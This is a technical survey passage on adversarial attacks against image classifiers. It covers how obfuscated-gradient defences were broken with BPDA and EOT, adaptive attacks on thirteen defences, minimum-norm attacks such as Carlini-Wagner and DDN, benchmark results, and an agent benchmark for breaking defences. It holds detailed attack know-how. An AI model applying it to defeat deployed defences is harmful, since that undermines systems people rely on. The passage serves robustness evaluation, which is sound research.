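*Thermometer encoding*, a defence of this kind, turns each pixel into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, a pixel value of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The defence's designers reported 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.031, or eight grey levels. Athalye and colleagues used a ramp as a stand-in for each jump from zero to one, and their attack reduced accuracy to 0%.

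### Averaging over the randomness

Random defences call for Expectation over Transformation, or EOT. At each step, the attack draws several random versions of the defence, computes the gradient for each and follows the average. This works because the gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[f(t(x))\big] = \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big]$$

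where $t$ is a random transformation and $\mathbb{E}_t$ is the average over all of them. Suppose the gradient for one pixel averages 1 but varies from draw to draw in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5. A single draw has the correct sign only 58% of the time. The average of 10 draws is correct 74% of the time, and the average of 100 draws 98%. The attack can also use few draws per step and rely on later steps to cancel the errors.

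Xie and colleagues' defence for ImageNet resizes each image to a random size and pads it with zeros at a random position, giving about 12,500 possible combinations. They tested it against an attack that used a small fixed set of these combinations, and the classifier kept 32.8% accuracy. They wrote that attacking many more would be computationally "impossible". An attack using expectation over transformation (EOT) instead sampled new combinations at every step and reduced accuracy to zero. An attack on an image counted as a success only if the classifier got the image wrong in all ten trials.

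Guo and colleagues proposed rebuilding images from patches of clean ones, or deleting random pixels and filling the gaps. Both methods are random and have no useful derivative. An attack combining BPDA and EOT defeated them on ImageNet, making the classifier output the attacker's chosen label every time.

For defences with long loops, an attacker can sometimes avoid the loop by changing variables. Defense-GAN uses a generator $G$, a network that turns a list of numbers $z$ into an image of a digit. To classify an image, it first searches for the $z$ whose output is closest to that image, then classifies the output. Athalye and colleagues searched directly over $z$:

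$$\text{minimise } \|G(z)-x\|_2^2 + c\,f(G(z))$$

One attack on Defense-GAN used the Carlini-Wagner objective with the generator in place of the tanh function. It found adversarial examples among the generator's own outputs every time, at about 1.5 times the usual distortion. A perfect Defense-GAN would have returned these images unchanged, and the classifier would have misclassified them. The actual defence searches imperfectly and often returns a different image, so this attack failed against it. An attack using BPDA succeeded on 45% of images.

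### Seven of nine defences in 2018

Athalye and colleagues examined these defences in a survey of nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. They chose the papers that claimed robustness against white-box attackers without a mathematical guarantee, along with the study of local intrinsic dimensionality. Seven of the nine defences relied on obfuscated gradients. The survey's attacks defeated six of these completely and the seventh, Defense-GAN, partly. The table covers all seven except local intrinsic dimensionality. Accuracy figures in different rows are not comparable, because the datasets and the limits on changes to the image differ.

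| Defence | Obstacle | Remedy | Accuracy first reported | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | No useful derivative | BPDA | 50% | 0% |
| Image transformations | No useful derivative, randomness | BPDA and EOT | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Randomness | EOT | 32.8% | 0% |
| Random pruning of neurons | Randomness | EOT | tested with one-step attack only | 0% |
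| PixelDefend | Long loop | BPDA | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Long loop | BPDA | over 95% (best version) | 55% |

The Carlini-Wagner attack had been part of the original evidence for Defense-GAN. Its designers ran the attack through the whole loop with no limit on distortion, and it fooled the strongest version less than 5% of the time. As in the test of local intrinsic dimensionality, such failures without a limit mean that the search got stuck. This is one of five warning signs of obfuscated gradients that Athalye and colleagues list:

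- One-step attacks do better than iterative ones.
- Attacks that do not use the network's gradients do better than white-box attacks.
- Attacks with no limit on distortion do not always succeed.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient descent finds none.
- Allowing a larger change does not raise the success rate.

Thermometer encoding showed the second sign. When combined with adversarial training, it had a reported accuracy of 80% under a white-box attack but only 67% on adversarial images transferred from another network. BPDA reduced its accuracy to 30%.

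### What held up: adversarial training

The two remaining defences did not obfuscate gradients. Both train the network on adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues had done this with their one-step method, and Madry and colleagues did it with a much stronger attack. Their training solves

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \text{loss}(x+\delta,\,y;\,\theta)\Big]$$

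where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. For every training image, projected gradient descent searches for the most damaging change within $\epsilon$, and the training algorithm then adjusts the weights to classify that changed image correctly. The finished classifier has no cleaning step, randomness or loop to get in the way of an attack.

Madry and colleagues' network kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when Athalye and colleagues attacked it with projected gradient descent, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.031. Athalye and colleagues could not refute the claims made for the network, and Madry and colleagues had also checked for all five warning signs. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that switching from cross-entropy to the Carlini-Wagner margin loss usually changes the result by a few percentage points at most,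 so a large change is a reason to suspect the attack.

The other defence that survived, by Na and colleagues, is a form of adversarial training that needs less computation. Its accuracy was only about 15% at half that limit, where Madry and colleagues' network kept over 70%. Na and colleagues had tested their network properly with the Carlini-Wagner attack and reported roughly the same 15%, so their claim held up when several more impressive claims for other defences did not.

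Adversarial training has clear drawbacks. In 2018, researchers still found it difficult to apply to ImageNet. By 2022 it was practical there, at least for smaller changes to the images. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, fine-tuned a network this way on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. With changes to each pixel value limited to 2/255, the network correctly classified 72% of clean images and 42% of attacked ones. Doubling the limit for both training and testing reduced these figures to 65% and 27%.

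Protection against one kind of change, such as L-infinity, also carries over poorly to others, such as L1. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes adversarial training as robust in practice, but says it still scales badly to larger models, does not transfer between kinds of attack, and lowers accuracy on clean images. It concludes that no defence yet combines scalability, guarantees and practical robustness satisfactorily.

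Adding another defence to adversarial training often made the network less robust. For example, adding thermometer encoding reduced accuracy under attack from 47% to 30%. The added defence also obstructs the attack used in training, so the network learns only from weak adversarial examples.

### Thirteen defences that had been through better tests

By 2020, the designers of nearly every new defence tested it with an adaptive attack, one built specifically to break it. Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen defences from leading conferences and weakened all of them. At least five had already been tested with a Carlini-Wagner attack, and two more with its margin loss. Passing those tests was weak evidence of robustness, for several reasons.

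Some defences were tested with attacks on the undefended classifier instead of the full system. One defence, based on the Fourier transform, compresses each image to remove changes that affect only a few pixels. Its designers used Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack to make examples against the classifier alone, then compressed them and found that most no longer worked. They claimed over 75% accuracy on MNIST with 55 changed pixels, although changing 25 can be enough to make people label an image differently. Tramèr and colleagues ran the same L0 attack on the classifier with the compression step included. The attack changed a median of 14.8 pixels, about the same as on an undefended network.

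Other attacks had stopped too early. One defence trains several networks to make different predictions about the less likely classes and averages their outputs. Its designers ran the Carlini-Wagner attack for 1,000 steps, which is rather few when the attack must also search for $c$, and projected gradient descent for only 10. They reported 48.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for changes of up to 0.01. Taking more and larger steps cut this accuracy to 10%, and repeated runs with a second kind of attack reduced it to zero.

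*k-Winners-Take-All* proposed keeping only the largest values in each layer and setting the rest to zero. It tested this defence with attacks of only 20 to 40 steps and measured robustness by the largest change to any pixel. The Carlini-Wagner attack minimises L2 distortion instead, so it should have done far worse than attacks designed for that measure. It came within a few percentage points of them, which suggests that those attacks were failing as well. An attack that averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly shifted copies of the image cut the accuracy of the adversarially trained version from a claimed 50% to 0.16%.

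*The Odds are Odd* is a detector that adds noise to an image and checks whether the logits change more than they would for a clean image. It caught Carlini-Wagner examples because they sit next to the decision boundary. It caught projected gradient descent examples for the opposite reason, since they have abnormally high confidence. Tramèr and colleagues aimed between the two. They took a clean image $x_t$ from another class and minimised

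$$\|Z(x') - Z(x_t)\|_2^2$$

so that the adversarial image would have ordinary logits for its new label. The detector's claimed detection rate was 71.4%. It caught 17% of these images, and none once the attack also averaged over the noise. A similar attack, which matched hidden features instead of logits, always fooled a complicated generative classifier on CIFAR-10 that had withstood the standard Carlini-Wagner attack.

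The margin loss can also be a poor fit for part of a defence. The designers of one system, which has a classifier and a separate detector for each class, used the margin loss to fool the classifier. They then raised the scores of the other classes' detectors, although only the detector for the predicted class matters. Tramèr and colleagues picked one target class, fooled the classifier and then that class's detector, and repeated this for every class. Accuracy fell from 30% to 11%. A second version of the defence fell from 55% to 37%, so a defence broken in this study could still keep some of its accuracy.

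The margin loss did better than cross-entropy against two other defences. The attack on one of them took plain gradient steps instead of following only the gradient's sign, and it succeeded 8.5% of the time with cross-entropy and over 32% with the margin loss. When a network is confident, the gradient of cross-entropy shrinks and plain steps become tiny, which the margin loss avoids.

The other defence combines many small classifiers through an error-correcting code. Its reported accuracy was nearly 40% even when an attacker could change each pixel by 0.5. At that limit an attacker can turn every image into the same flat grey, so no ten-class classifier could do much better than 10%. The defence applied logarithms to outputs it had already squashed, which made the gradients numerically unstable. At a limit of 0.031, removing those steps and switching to the margin loss cut accuracy from 57%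 to under 20%. Targeting each wrong class in turn, with several random starts, cut it to under 5%.

Transfer tests had also given false reassurance about defences. Tramèr and colleagues observe that even the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time, so these attacks can rarely disprove a claim of less than about 50% accuracy. This limits the usefulness of the transfer test that Carlini and Wagner recommended in 2016.

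### Checklists and their limits

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) had tried to turn this experience into general advice. It includes a checklist of common mistakes, but describes the items as "neither necessary nor sufficient" and warns that following them blindly would probably do harm. It also shows that much of the effort goes into rebuilding defences. For the ICLR defences, Athalye and colleagues had spent five times as long on this as on the attacks.

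Athalye and colleagues had cautioned that the five warning signs might not cover every case, but researchers began to treat their absence as proof that a defence did not obfuscate gradients. Popovic and colleagues found that parametric noise injection showed none of the five signs but still obfuscated gradients. This defence adds random noise to a network's weights, in amounts that the network learns during adversarial training.

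Popovic and colleagues trained networks with and without the noise on 100 ImageNet classes and allowed changes of up to 4/255. Under projected gradient descent, the noise seemed to raise accuracy from 50.9% to 60.6%. When the attack averaged the gradient over 25 draws of the noise, accuracy was 44.5%, lower than without the defence. The same reversal occurred for every version of the noise they tried and for a second type of network. They recommend adding this averaging (EOT) to the checks for random defences, but accept that it would not catch every case either.

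### A tropical layer in 2025

Newer architectures can still stop the standard attack by accident. In 2024, Pasque and colleagues replaced the last layer of an image classifier with one based on tropical geometry, a branch of mathematics built on maximums and sums. For each class, the new layer adds a list of learned weights to the previous layer's outputs, then subtracts the smallest result from the largest. The classifier picks the class with the smallest difference. With this layer, the network seemed to resist several attacks, including Carlini-Wagner.

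*Tropical Bisectors and Carlini-Wagner Attacks* (Grindstaff, Lindberg and colleagues, 2025) explains why the attack makes little progress. Suppose the sums for one class are 1, 3 and 2, so the difference between the largest and smallest is 2. Only those two values affect the gradient. The attack can therefore lower the 3 with a change that also raises the 2, and once the second value overtakes the first, the attack has to lower that one instead. Comparing two classes involves four such extremes, so the search swings back and forth.

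Carlini and Wagner had met this problem in 2016 with the L-infinity distance, and solved it by penalising every value above a threshold. Grindstaff and colleagues adapted this solution and treated the smallest values in a similar way. They also tried ten random starting points. The table shows the success rates on MNIST for two base networks.

| Network | Standard attack | Modified attack | Standard, ten starts | Modified, ten starts |
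|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet5, ordinary last layer | 97% | not applicable | 100% | not applicable |
| LeNet5, tropical | 61% | 72% | 73% | 98% |
| Modified LeNet5, ordinary last layer | 97% | not applicable | 100% | not applicable |
| Modified LeNet5, tropical | 42% | 63% | 59% | 87% |

The attack has no limit on distortion, so the remaining 13% of failures are probably due to a weak search. Even on the ordinary networks, it missed 3% of images from a single start. The tropical layer may still have a small real effect, since with ten starts the average distortion was 1.26 for the tropical LeNet5 and 0.94 for the ordinary one.

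### Can AI agents do the testing?

By 2025, researchers had shown that more than thirty peer-reviewed defences were ineffective. Breaking defences is repetitive but hard to standardise, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". They meant that no fixed attack would work on every defence, which is a different matter from having a language model read a paper, study the code and write a new attack.

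*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that tests whether an AI agent can break defences. The agent receives a defence's paper and code and has to write a program that produces successful adversarial examples. To build the benchmark, the researchers searched more than 600,000 papers for defences with public code. They found 211 suitable papers but could get the code from only 46 to run, which gave them 51 working implementations. They added 24 simplified defences from a course on evaluating robustness.

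An agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the course exercises but only 13% of the research defences. The agent that broke the most research defences broke 21% of them and 54% of the exercises. The exercises implement real ideas from the literature in short, clean programs, so much of the difficulty of breaking the research defences seems to come from their messy code. Giving the agents a published attack on the defence did not help much.

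These results date from March 2025, and coding agents have become far more capable since then, so the figures understate what current agents could do. A successful attack in the benchmark also does not prove that the original defence fails, because Carlini and colleagues sometimes had to simplify a defence or guess its settings.

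## Faster successors and the attack's standing, 2018 to 2026

Much of the Carlini-Wagner attack's running time goes on finding the trade-off constant $c$. Most later minimum-norm attacks balance size against misclassification more cheaply.

### Adding an L1 term

The elastic-net attack is the closest relative and saves no time. Chen and colleagues kept the margin loss $f$ and the search for $c$, and added the L1 distance to the objective:

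$$\text{minimise } c\,f(x+\delta) + \beta\,\|\delta\|_1 + \|\delta\|_2^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n$$

In the linear example from DeepFool, two pixels have weights 3 and 4 and the score must fall by 1. With $\beta = 0$, the best solution lowers the pixels by 0.12 and 0.16. At $\beta = 0.5$ the amounts are 0.08 and 0.19, and at $\beta = 1.5$ the first pixel is unchanged and the second falls by 0.25. Compared with $\beta = 0$, this last solution reduces the L1 distance from 0.28 to 0.25 but increases the L2 distance from 0.20 to 0.25. The user chooses whether the attack returns the successful image from its search with the smallest combined distance or the one with the smallest L1 distance.

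### DDN: size and direction apart

In 2018 Rony and colleagues removed $c$ altogether. Their attack, DDN (for "decoupled direction and norm"), keeps the change at a definite length $\epsilon$, uses the gradient only to turn it, and adjusts the length according to whether the current image fools the network. It starts from the original image with $\epsilon_0 = 1$. Each step $k$ then computes

$$g_k = \alpha\, m\,\frac{\nabla_x \text{loss}(x'_{k-1}, y)}{\|\nabla_x \text{loss}(x'_{k-1}, y)\|_2}$$

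$$\epsilon_k = \begin{cases}(1-\gamma)\,\epsilon_{k-1} & \text{if } x'_{k-1} \text{ is adversarial}\\ (1+\gamma)\,\epsilon_{k-1} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

$$x'_k = \text{clip}\left(x + \epsilon_k\,\frac{\delta_{k-1}+g_k}{\|\delta_{k-1}+g_k\|_2},\ 0,\ 1\right)$$

Here $\delta_{k-1}$ is the current change, $\alpha$ is the length of the gradient step and $\gamma$ is the fraction by which the size grows or shrinks. The loss is cross-entropy. For an untargeted attack, $y$ is the correct label and $m = 1$, so the step raises the loss. For a targeted attack, $y$ is the target label and $m = -1$. The attack returns the successful image with the smallest change found during the run.

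In the linear example used earlier to choose $c$, the boundary lies at distance 2. With $\gamma = 0.05$, the perturbation's length grows from 1 to 2.08 in 15 steps and the label changes. The next step shrinks it to 1.97, which fails, and the one after lengthens it to 2.07, which succeeds. Each such pair of steps multiplies the length by $1-\gamma^2 = 0.9975$, so the successful images get closer to the boundary. After 45 steps, the shortest successful perturbation has length 2.002.

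DDN can use cross-entropy, which Carlini and Wagner had moved away from, because it throws away the gradient's length and lets the predicted label decide the size. The margin loss was the right answer to a problem that the weighted sum had created. (One weakness does remain. If the gradient has rounded to exactly zero, as on some distilled networks, there is no direction left to normalise.)

Rony and colleagues report that their DDN attack achieves distortions comparable to the Carlini-Wagner attack's in as few as 100 steps, roughly a hundredth of the usual number. In untargeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images, DDN did better in under ten minutes than the older attack did in more than 35 hours.

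That made DDN fast enough to use in training. On MNIST, with L2 changes of up to 1.5, a network trained on DDN examples kept 87.2% accuracy, against 67.3% for one trained by Madry and colleagues' method. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 0.5, the accuracies were 67.6% and 56.1%. The comparison probably favours DDN, because Madry and colleagues designed their training around L-infinity changes.

### Adjusting the balance during the search

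FMN ("fast minimum-norm"), which Pintor and colleagues published in 2021, also works with a current size, and it supports the L0, L1 and L-infinity distances as well as L2. Until it first fools the network, it estimates the distance to the boundary by dividing the margin by the size of the gradient. In the linear example, its first estimate is 4 divided by 2, which is exactly right. After a success it shrinks the current size towards the best result so far, and after a later failure it increases the size. These adjustments get smaller during the run, whereas DDN's stay at the same percentage.

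Other successors kept the weighted sum but let the weight change during a single run. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* adapts a standard method for constrained problems. In its textbook form, the method minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + \frac{1}{2\rho}\Big(\max(0,\ \mu+\rho f)^2 - \mu^2\Big)$$

where $f$ is the margin without the lower cut-off, and then replaces $\mu$ with $\max(0, \mu + \rho f)$. While the attack is failing, $f$ is positive and the weight $\mu$ rises. Once the image is past the boundary, $\mu$ falls. In the linear example with $\rho = 1$ and $\mu$ starting at 0, successive rounds settle at distances of 1.33, 1.78, 1.93 and 1.98. Meanwhile $\mu$ approaches 2, the threshold that the Carlini-Wagner attack finds by trial and error. A plain squared penalty would need an ever larger constant to get that close. The published attack goes further and updates the weight after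 each gradient step instead of finishing each round first.

The primal-dual attacks that Matyasko and Chau proposed in 2021 are closely related to the Carlini-Wagner attack. PDGD alternately adjusts the image to lower the weighted sum of distance and misclassification loss, and the weight to raise that sum. PDPGD handles the distance with a shrinkage step like the elastic-net attack's, which lets it work with distances that are not smooth, such as L1.

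### A margin loss without a scale

AutoAttack, from *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, became the usual test for published defences. It is a fixed-budget package of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two of them are versions of APGD, a form of projected gradient descent that sets its own step sizes, and one of these raises the difference-of-logits-ratio loss:

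$$\text{DLR}(x', y) = -\,\frac{Z(x')_y - \max_{i\neq y} Z(x')_i}{Z(x')_{(1)} - Z(x')_{(3)}}$$

The numerator is the correct class's lead over its best rival, the same quantity that an untargeted Carlini-Wagner attack pushes down. The denominator is the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. Multiplying every logit by the same number multiplies both gaps, so the ratio stays put. For the cat photograph:

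| | Logits 2, 1, −1 | Logits 200, 100, −100 |
|---|---|---|
| Lead of cat over dog | 1 | 100 |
| Logit-ratio loss | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Cross-entropy for cat | 0.35 | about $4 \times 10^{-44}$ |

If an attack moves the logits to 1.4, 1.6 and −1, the ratio becomes 0.08, and a positive value means that the label has changed. Multiplying all three logits by the same positive number would not change the ratio.

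This correction matters for attacks that skip the search for $c$. The original Carlini-Wagner attack doesn't need it, because its search compensates for the scale.

### How close the attack comes to the true minimum

All these comparisons are between upper bounds on the smallest distance at which an adversarial example exists. In 2017, Carlini, Katz, Barrett and Dill computed the true minimum for a very small MNIST network. They used a solver that can prove whether any adversarial example exists within a given distance, and reduced that distance until the solver showed that no closer example existed. The distortions found by Carlini and Wagner's method were typically about a tenth larger than the proven minimum.

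This is reassuring, but it is not direct evidence about the L2 attack, because the solver handles only piecewise-linear functions, which include the L-infinity and L1 distances but not the squared L2 distance. A network small enough for exact proofs may also be easier to attack well than a large one.

### The attack in a large benchmark

Without a true minimum, the best available reference is the smallest change that any known attack has found. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, built one by running 102 implementations of 20 attacks on CIFAR-10 networks, and a smaller selection on ImageNet. For each network they plot accuracy against the permitted size of the change. Stronger attacks leave less area under this curve, and an attack's score is

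$$\xi = \frac{\rho\,\epsilon_0 - A}{\rho\,\epsilon_0 - A^*}$$

where $\rho$ is the accuracy on clean images, $A$ is the area for the attack, $A^*$ is the area when every image gets the best result from any attack, and $\epsilon_0$ is the size at which that best curve reaches zero. Suppose a network has 90% clean accuracy and the best curve reaches zero at 2, with an area of 0.60. An attack that leaves an area of 0.78 scores $(1.80 - 0.78)/(1.80 - 0.60)$, or 85%.

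Under L2 on CIFAR-10, DDN and APGD share the top score of 92.9%. The targeted version of APGD gets 92.2%, PDGD 91.7% and FMN 90.8%. DDN also leads on ImageNet. The Carlini-Wagner attack is outside the top five on both datasets, and its CIFAR-10 scores depend heavily on who wrote the code:

| Version | Undefended | Certified defence | Training for unseen attacks | k-Winners-Take-All | Adversarial training | Mean |
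|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvLib | 96.0 | 58.2 | 81.3 | 79.0 | 94.4 | 81.8 |
| Foolbox | 95.8 | 58.3 | 77.0 | 67.3 | 94.4 | 78.6 |
| CleverHans | 95.5 | 44.0 | 95.2 | 61.2 | 95.5 | 78.3 |
| ART | 84.8 | 46.6 | 88.6 | 58.0 | 68.8 | 69.4 |
| Torchattacks | 65.3 | 60.3 | 44.8 | 69.3 | 84.4 | 64.8 |
| DDN (Foolbox) | 98.0 | 88.7 | 97.9 | 83.2 | 96.6 | 92.9 |

These scores come from a much shortened attack. The benchmark allows 2,000 passes through the network per image, counting forward and backward passes separately, which is enough for about 1,000 ordinary steps. The full schedule of nine rounds of 10,000 steps would take 180,000 passes, so Cinà and colleagues cut both the rounds and the search for $c$. If the budget were split equally among nine rounds, each would get about 111 steps, after which a black or white pixel has barely begun to change under the tanh change of variables.

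Even so, three versions came within about three points of DDN on the undefended network. Much of the gap in the means comes from the certified defence. The benchmark is therefore good evidence that DDN gives better results for the same modest amount of computation, but it does not show how the full 2016 schedule would compare.

Some of the spread between libraries comes from implementation details. ART computes the gradients of the two logits in the margin separately, so every step needs an extra backward pass and the attack uses up its budget sooner. The choice of loss can matter more. On ImageNet under L2, AdvLib's version of APGD scored 95.9% and the original code 36.2%. Cinà and colleagues note that AdvLib uses the logit-ratio loss by default, whereas the original used cross-entropy, but they did not vary the loss alone to measure how much of the gap it explains.

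The benchmark also ranks attacks by its own makers. Rony is the lead author of DDN, Pintor and Biggio worked on FMN, and Cinà worked on the leading L0 attack. The scoring is mechanical, the code is public, and a tie at the top between DDN and another group's attack doesn't look like favouritism. But each group presumably knows best how to set up its own method.

The leading attacks are alike mainly in how they control their steps. Nearly all of them normalise or project the gradient, so that its original length does not determine how far the image moves, and the top-ranked ones reduce the step size as they run. Few use Adam, whose scaling gives the Carlini-Wagner attack part of the same benefit. But that attack's total loss still combines two terms, and it has to repeat the optimisation to find the right balance between them.

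### Teams of attacks in 2026

*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, July 2026) assembles minimum-norm attacks into teams and compares them with AutoAttack. Its L2 pool contains DDN, FMN, the augmented-Lagrangian attack, PDGD, PDPGD and a new minimum-norm version of APGD, but not the Carlini-Wagner attack.

A greedy procedure builds each team, starting with no budget and repeatedly giving more passes to whichever attack improves the average score most per extra pass. The candidates include runs from random starts and runs aimed at particular wrong labels. Scionis and colleagues built the teams on 17 defended networks and tested them on 13 others, at budgets of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 passes. Under L2, the procedure chose the augmented-Lagrangian attack, PDGD and two forms of APGD, one using cross-entropy and the other the logit-ratio loss. DDN got no passes despite ranking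 first in AttackBench; even a strong attack adds little to a team that already finds the same examples.

At AutoAttack's usual perturbation sizes, 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 3.0 on ImageNet, the L2 teams left accuracy as low as AutoAttack did, or lower, on all 13 test networks at every budget. With 12,000 passes, accuracy was on average 1.5 percentage points lower than under AutoAttack. The largest difference was on an ImageNet network, whose accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the team. AutoAttack used between 372 and 7,006 passes on the test networks, so the 12,000-pass team had more computation. But the 4,000-pass team also matched or beat AutoAttack on networks where AutoAttack used far more passes.

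Over the whole curve, the 12,000-pass team matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of the 13. This comparison is less direct. AutoAttack reports accuracy at only one perturbation size at a time, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten sizes and joined the points with straight lines.

The two methods' results are fairly close on most networks. Each test used 1,000 images, so a difference of a tenth of a percentage point is a single image. All the attacks in the pool rely on gradients, which makes the teams unsuitable for testing defences that obstruct gradients. Scionis and colleagues did not run the Carlini-Wagner attack, so their results don't show what it would have added, but a good L2 evaluation evidently no longer needs it.

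### What "robust to C&W" can mean

Many papers still report results against the attack, often using a library's implementation. One such library, Torchattacks, sets $c$ to 1 and takes 50 steps by default. Its technical report, *Torchattacks* (Kim, 2020), gives an example with 100 steps, also at $c = 1$. Because the library never searches for $c$, its default run uses fewer than a thousandth of the steps in Carlini's full schedule.

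A fixed $c$ is the more serious problem. In the linear example, where $c$ must be at least 2, the default of 1 would stop the attack halfway to the boundary, the library would return the original image, and the researcher would record the prediction as robust. Dividing every logit by 100 would raise the minimum $c$ to 200 without changing any labels, so a defence could pass this test just by shrinking its logits. Adversarially trained networks often need a larger $c$, so the default is most likely to fail on the networks that people want to test. The library's documentation warns that the default makes adversarial images hard to get, but the higher value it suggests, "like 1", is already the default.

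Fifty steps are also few, because at the standard learning rate of 0.01 Adam can change each $w$ by only about 0.5 in that time. That moves a mid-grey pixel from 0.5 to 0.73, but a pixel at 0.99 only to about 0.97. This is plenty for an undefended CIFAR-10 network, where the necessary changes are around one grey level, but may be too little for a robust one.

The code can stop even earlier. Ten times during the run, it checks the loss summed over all the images in the batch, and if the sum has risen since the last check, it ends the attack for every image. Whether one image counts as robust can therefore depend on which other images are in its batch. In AttackBench, which gave the attack a longer run, the Torchattacks version still stopped after an average of 201 forward passes on the undefended network. On the k-Winners-Take-All network, its success rate was 51.4%, but the network apparently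 misclassified about 34.5% of the images before any attack, so the attack fooled only about a quarter of the rest. AdvLib's version reached 94.8% on the same network.

Recent papers do not always give enough detail to rule out such problems. Takahashi, Yamabe and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, studied image classifiers that subtract one attention map from another. The L2 attack needed larger changes to the images to succeed every time on their deeper networks, and they took this as support for their theory that depth cancels small disturbances. The paper links to a third-party PyTorch implementation of the attack but gives no value for $c$, kappa or the number of steps. The attack eventually succeeded every time, so it was not simply broken, but a search that works less well on deeper networks would produce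 the same trend.

Researchers also use the name for different attacks. Xuan, Yang and Li's 2025 study of softmax temperature used "Carlini-Wagner" to mean an attack with a fixed limit on the change to the image, and Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested their 2026 detector against one with an L2 limit of 3.0. Either can be a reasonable test, but accuracy under a fixed-budget attack can't be compared with the average distortion from a minimum-norm search. Other work mentions the attack only as background. In *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025) describe it as a stronger benchmark than the fast gradient sign method, but test two vision-language models with projected gradient descent alone.

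Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, warn against relying on off-the-shelf implementations without checking them. A simple check for this attack is to run it on an undefended network with no limit on distortion. It should always succeed, and at roughly the distances others have reported. The Torchattacks version had 100% success in AttackBench, so it would have passed the first part of this check, but it would have failed the part on distance.

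### Does L2 robustness carry over to other distances?

Carlini and Wagner advised defenders in 2016 to concentrate on the L2 distance, arguing that a defence that stopped their L2 attack would also stop their L0 and L∞ attacks. This argument has some merit for the L0 attack, which runs the L2 attack at every stage and cannot start if that fails. But real defences at best increase the distance to the nearest adversarial example, and a large L2 distance guarantees little about the L0 and L∞ distances.

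For an image with $n$ pixel values, the distances obey

$$\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sqrt{n}} \le \|\delta\|_\infty \le \|\delta\|_2 \le \|\delta\|_1$$

If a CIFAR-10 image has no adversarial example within an L2 distance of 0.5, an attacker must change at least one of its 3,072 pixel values by more than $0.5/\sqrt{3{,}072}$, or about 0.009, which is about 2.3 grey levels. The L1 distance must also exceed 0.5. The usual tests allow changes of up to eight grey levels under L-infinity and a distance of up to 12 under L1, so robustness at 0.5 under L2 leaves adversarial examples possible across most of both ranges.

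In the 2026 ensemble study, Scionis and colleagues attacked each network under every distance, so their results can be used to check this on real networks. The table gives the accuracy of four CIFAR-10 networks against the 12,000-pass teams.

| Network | Trained against | L2, up to 0.5 | L-infinity, up to 8/255 | L1, up to 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engstrom | L2 | 70.4% | 30.1% | 27.1% |
| Cui | L-infinity | 70.1% | 67.9% | 9.5% |
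| Rade | L2 | 77.1% | 44.0% | 43.6% |
| Jiang | L1 | 62.2% | 35.7% | 51.7% |

The columns use different limits, so a drop from one to the next means little by itself. In the first two rows, the Engstrom and Cui networks are almost equally robust under L2, but Cui's is 38 points ahead under L-infinity and 18 points behind under L1. Testing only with L2 attacks, however good, would not show these differences.
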